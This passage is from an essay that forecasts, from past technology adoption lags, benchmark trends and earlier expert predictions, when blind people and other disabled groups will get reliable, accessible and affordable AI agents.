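Four cases are too few for a numerical forecast of AI's availability lag. If that lag were a random draw from the same pool as the lags for the telephone, television, the web and the iPhone, each of the five would be equally likely to be the longest or the shortest. AI's lag would therefore have a one-in-five chance of exceeding 88 years and a one-in-five chance of falling below zero, meaning that disabled people got AI first. The range from 0 to 88 years would have only a 60% chance of containing it.

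Few people expect an 88-year wait for accessible AI, because technology now spreads faster. The four cases are therefore not a random sample, and a forecaster has to explain which of them resemble AI and why. The cases are more useful as evidence about what causes delays, such as who pays for a product and who controls it.

AI also changes so quickly that a short wait may span several versions. Similarly, digital mobile phones replaced analogue ones that had only just become accessible. If each change shuts a group out for L months and changes come every G months, the group lacks access for L/G of the time. A two-week fault every three months leaves the group without access about 15% of the time, and a six-month wait for a product that its maker replaces every year leaves it without access half the time.

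This formula applies to changes in the interface. When a company puts a better model behind an app that already works with a screen reader, blind users can get it on the same day as everyone else. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. A new wait starts when companies release new kinds of product, such as AI browsers and agents.

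Finally, some of AI's benefits need no accessible interface. If AI helps find a new medicine, a blind patient can take it as easily as a sighted one, provided someone pays for it. Disabled people often face delays in getting funding too. *Over the Horizon* describes cases in which funders would pay for a device that only produced speech but not for a cheaper laptop that could do that and more. Insurers also did not pay for remote medical appointments on the same terms as in-person visits. The history of telephones and captions is little help in predicting how soon disabled people will get new treatments. That forecast would need a history of medicines, incomes and insurance.

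### Will AI spread slowly or quickly?

How soon anyone will gain from AI is also in dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread like electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and build on. They expect the largest effects to take decades because institutions and regulators adapt slowly, even if AI's abilities improve quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use in firms, supports part of this argument. It says that after adopting the tool, firms still have to find uses for it and reorganise work around it. It also suggests that larger firms may pull ahead.

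The opposing view is that AI may help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that a system able to learn on the job and adapt to each workplace could solve problems that held up earlier technologies, while competition between companies and countries would add pressure to use it. The review finds that current evidence fits either view. People have taken up AI very quickly, but the effect on whole economies has not appeared. That could mean slow integration, or the early part of a "J-curve", in which firms bear the costs of reorganising before output rises.

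Even estimates of how fast people took up AI depend on the starting date. Anthropic (2025) reports that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that AI spread faster than the internet in the United States, counting from the launch of ChatGPT. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model released in February 2019, and finds that 39 to 45% of adults were using generative AI in years five and six. Home internet access reached that share of households in year five, so on this count AI has roughly matched the internet. Personal computers reached it in year 22 and electricity in year 26.

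*Grounded Scaling* (2026), which disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's slow view, proposes a way to test it. Smooth improvement in agents' success rates would support the view, while a sudden jump once agents work in software that can reliably check their results would count against it.

AI's abilities have improved quickly, whichever view of adoption is right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

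These results are a reason to expect capable agents soon, but mathematics scores don't measure whether a blind person keeps a job. Both views could be right about different benefits. A person can start using image descriptions or captions without anyone else's help, and these tools have spread quickly. Gains at work, in school and in healthcare are likely to come more slowly because an employer, a teacher or an insurer has to change something. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* also cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Disabled people seeking a first job in those occupations may see losses before gains.

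### Past accessibility forecasts

National Council on Disability reports from 1996 and 2006 described what technology would soon do for disabled people. The table covers the claims specific enough to check. Many describe only what "could" happen, and none includes a probability, so the verdicts involve some judgement.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people who rely on outside firms for access will be 6 to 12 months behind | 1996 | Windows took seven years to get a standard interface for screen readers | far too optimistic |
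| Blind people can have food labels read aloud by faxing them to an email service | 1996 | Phone software read printed text from 2008 | right use, wrong method |
| Deaf people will read live captions in their glasses | 1996 | Free phone captions came in 2019, and glasses a few years later | right, after about 25 years |
| A pocket "Companion" for people with cognitive impairments will be possible early in the next century | 1996 | Phones had most of the parts by about 2015 | parts on time, whole product late |
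| A text reader the size of a candy bar is feasible | 2006 | Phone software did this in 2008 | right |
| Ordinary products may be able to prompt people through tasks within a decade | 2006 | Siri could set spoken reminders in 2011 | right about the technology |
| People may soon talk to products | 2006 | Siri arrived in 2011, with a setting for atypical speech in 2024 | right for most people |
| The gap between new products and the means to use them will grow | 2006 | It shrank for smartphones and persisted on the web | mixed |
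| Caption rules will not cover television shown online | 2006 | Netflix began streaming without captions a month later | right |

The Companion was the most ambitious idea. The 1996 report describes a fictional user, Tim, whose Companion reminds him of appointments, reads the names of buses and pays his fare. When he falls asleep on the bus and wakes up in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, the device calms him, asks him questions and connects him to a trained person, who sends a taxi. Phones now have the maps, camera, payments and video calls, and chatbots can hold the conversation, but there still seems to be no product that dependably combines all this for people with intellectual disabilities. Vanderheiden and Kaine-Krolak warned that the technology would arrive long before anyone was ready to apply it well.

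The Council was better at predicting what technology would do, and which rules would fail, than when a particular group would benefit. Most of the functions arrived on ordinary phones rather than special equipment. Lowering the price also took longer than inventing the technology. The 2008 text-reading software cost more than $1,500, not including the phone. An iPhone version cost about $100 in 2014, and Microsoft released a free app, Seeing AI, in 2017. Both reports drew on the same research centre at the University of Wisconsin, so they are not two independent tests of forecasting skill.

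### What 32 experts expected in 2024

The most detailed recent forecasts come from a panel organised by the American Foundation for the Blind. Silverman, Baguhn and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering or Excluding*, report the views of 32 experts, 13 from private industry, 9 from non-profits, 7 from universities and 3 from the federal government or its contractors. They used the Delphi method, which tries to bring out agreement without letting reputations sway anyone:

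1. Researchers interviewed each expert in 2024 and turned the opinions into short statements.
2. The experts rated the statements anonymously on a seven-point scale.
3. They saw the average ratings and one another's reasons, then rated the disputed statements again.
4. A statement reached consensus if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.0 or less.

This method measures how closely the experts agreed, not how strongly they believed a statement. If all 32 rated a statement 5, it would reach consensus. If half rated it 4 and half rated it 7, the average would be higher, at 5.5, but the statement would not reach consensus because the standard deviation would be 1.5.

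The panel agreed that AI would "revolutionize" wayfinding for blind people within five years, by about 2029. But it also agreed that many AI tools coming into classrooms would be inaccessible, that new jobs such as supervising AI could be closed to disabled people, and that healthcare algorithms were likely to flag unusual treatment for refusal.

The full panel did not agree on whether there would be many driverless cars within ten years, or whether AI would make disabled people more employable. The American Foundation for the Blind later described the split over driverless cars as deep. The 13 industry experts were more optimistic about work than the full panel, agreeing that AI would help people stay employed after becoming disabled and would transform productivity within one to two years.

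Few of these statements had a date, so they will be hard to score. One dated statement was that large language models would plateau in one to three years. The panel was divided on it, and progress through 2026 has counted against it. The experts also agreed that blind people could not check AI-generated images because the tools could not describe them. That was already doubtful in 2024, because ChatGPT's paying customers had been able to ask about pictures since September 2023, though a model may repeat its own mistakes when it describes its own image. Of the 32 experts, 18 claimed expertise in image description, but only 6 did in driverless cars and 3 in using AI to decide who gets benefits, so the panel's views on those last two subjects deserve less weight.

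### A worked forecast for blind users

The forecast below illustrates how to estimate dates from past delays. Several of its inputs are guesses, and changing them changes the dates.

This forecast is about an AI agent that fully completes 90% of the ordinary computer tasks people give it, and that a blind person can start, follow, correct and stop without sighted help. The first two dates to estimate are when agents become that reliable and when a reliable agent works well for blind people.

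**Reliability.** GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 52.5% of the blind users' commands in the diary study. That is 0.1 in log-odds, so agents need to gain 2.1 to reach 90%, which is 2.2. The rate of improvement has to come from general tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored up to 62.9% on OSWorld, a standard test of computer tasks, as Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 86.0% on 1 August 2026. That is a rise from 0.5 to 1.8 in log-odds in ten months, or about 1.5 a year. At that pace, agents would reach 90% on the blind users' commands 2.1 / 1.5 = 1.4 years after August 2025, in early 2027.

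Longer jobs are harder, and OSWorld 2, a newer test, has tasks that take an agent much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores give credit for partly finished tasks. On Steel's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when every part had to be right. (Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for that run, so the score isn't strictly comparable with others.) The stricter score is the better measure for a blind user, who can't glance at the screen to see what is missing. At the same pace, going from 41.7% to 90% would take 1.7 years from autumn 2026, or until mid-2028.

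The products most comparable to AI are those whose makers controlled the whole product and added access through software. ChatGPT's iPhone app came six months after the website. The iPhone got its screen reader, VoiceOver, after two years, Android took three to four years to work by touch alone, and Windows Phone took four years to get a screen reader. The telephone and television are poor comparisons because much of their delay came from expensive equipment and arguments about who should pay.

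That gives a range of half a year to four years, which needs two adjustments:

- All four products had built-in access, so the range already assumes it. But several companies sell agents, and only the first accessible one sets the availability date. That lowers the top of the range to the iPhone's two years.
- Phones had a weak legal duty, whereas an agent that someone uses privately in the United States has none. Adding a year to the top of the range for this is a guess.

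The wait is then between half a year and three years. Adding this to the reliability dates puts the first reliable, accessible agent between mid-2027 and mid-2031. Companies could make agents accessible while they are still improving the models, which would make these dates earlier.

ChatGPT's speech feature reached everyone two months after paying customers got it, while text-reading software took six years to fall from more than $1,500 to about $100. Agents cost more to run than either. Steel lists one from Simular at $15.70 a task. People in the diary study gave their agent about 7.5 commands a day each (1,258 commands from 8 people over 21 days). At that price per command, they would each spend $118 a day, whereas a $20 monthly subscription would cover only about 9 cents a command. The real difference is much smaller, because many of the commands were as simple as changing a font. Agents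 also have a mass market, unlike the early text readers, so a wait of three months to three years for an ordinary price seems reasonable, which gives late 2027 to mid-2034.

The gap in use closes gradually, so this forecast counts any gap under 5 percentage points as parity. In 2021, disabled Americans were 1.05 log-odds behind other adults in smartphone ownership. If age explains two-fifths of that gap, as it did for home internet access, 0.63 remains. That difference shrinks to 5 points when about 94% of nondisabled people use the technology. Going from 50% to 94% would take about 11 years at the pace of smartphones (0.24 log-odds a year) and just under 6 at twice that pace. If half of nondisabled adults use AI agents by some point between 2028 and 2032, parity would come between about 2034 and 2043. It may never come if, for example, a tenth of disabled people never start using agents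 while nearly everyone else does. The smartphone figures cover all disabled adults, most of whom are not blind.

The table shows how the availability dates move when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Reliable agent | First accessible version |
|---|---|---|
| None | early 2027 to mid-2028 | mid-2027 to mid-2031 |
| Agent must complete 99% of tasks | mid-2028 to early 2030 | early 2029 to early 2033 |
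| Agents improve half as fast | mid-2028 to early 2030 | late 2028 to early 2033 |
| Outside firms have to add the access | early 2027 to mid-2028 | early 2031 to mid-2035 |

The 99% target is sensible to consider because, at 7.5 commands a day, a 90% success rate still means about five failures a week, while 99% means one every two weeks. The last row is based on Windows, where usable but unreliable screen readers arrived about four years after Windows 3.0 and Microsoft's own fix took seven. Relying on outside firms delays access by about four years, more than twice the delay from halving the pace of AI progress. Those firms could now use AI themselves, so the Windows comparison may be too pessimistic, but design decisions still seem to matter at least as much to blind users as the pace of AI progress.

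### Other groups and poorer countries

The same method gives rougher dates for other people, because there is less to compare them with.

| Group and product | First dependable version | Ordinary price | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people, computer-use agent | 2027 to 2031 | 2027 to 2034 | 2034 to 2043, or never |
| People with atypical speech, voice control | 2027 to 2033 | same, if phones include it | no baseline |
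| People with intellectual disabilities, everyday assistant | 2029 to 2036 | 2029 to 2039 | no baseline |
| Blind people in low-income countries, computer-use agent | depends on language | 2032 to 2043 | later than 2043 |

For people with atypical speech, the measure is the word error rate. Standard software had a median error rate of 31% in 2021, and the best entry in the 2025 competition averaged 8.1%. The recordings were different, but if the figures are comparable, errors halved about every two years. At that rate, the average would reach 5.1%, the 2017 figure for typical speakers, in late 2026. Someone whose speech produces three times as many errors would wait until about 2030. Adding the same half-year to three-year wait for a finished product gives a range of 2027 to 2033. If errors halved every four years, the range would extend to about 2037. People whose speech is hardest to recognise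 could fall outside the range, because they are the least likely to have contributed recordings.

An everyday assistant for people with intellectual disabilities has to be more dependable than a tool for editing documents, since a user like Tim might follow bad advice late at night. AI is forecast to reach the 99% reliability target between mid-2028 and early 2030. A suitable product could take another one to six years, the upper figure being how long deaf people waited to type requests to Siri, so it would arrive between 2029 and 2036. Price could add up to three more years. Laws also offer less to enforce, because most don't require WCAG's strictest level, AAA, which contains its rule on reading level. Chatbots can already rewrite a letter in simpler words, but the person has to know to ask and may be unable to tell when the simpler version is wrong.

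In low-income countries, the main delay affects people whether or not they are disabled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts AI use at over 50% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and under 10% in many lower-income economies. Going from 10% to 50% is a rise of 2.2 in log-odds, which takes 5 to 9 years at the two growth rates used above. Adding that to the price dates for blind users gives 2032 to 2043. A $20 monthly subscription would take 24% of the income of someone living on $1,000 a year, so the later dates are more likely unless companies charge less in poorer countries or offer a free version that does the same work. Phones could shorten the wait, since many people there own one but have never had a computer. The agent would also have to speak the user's language, which the first Android screen reader often did not.
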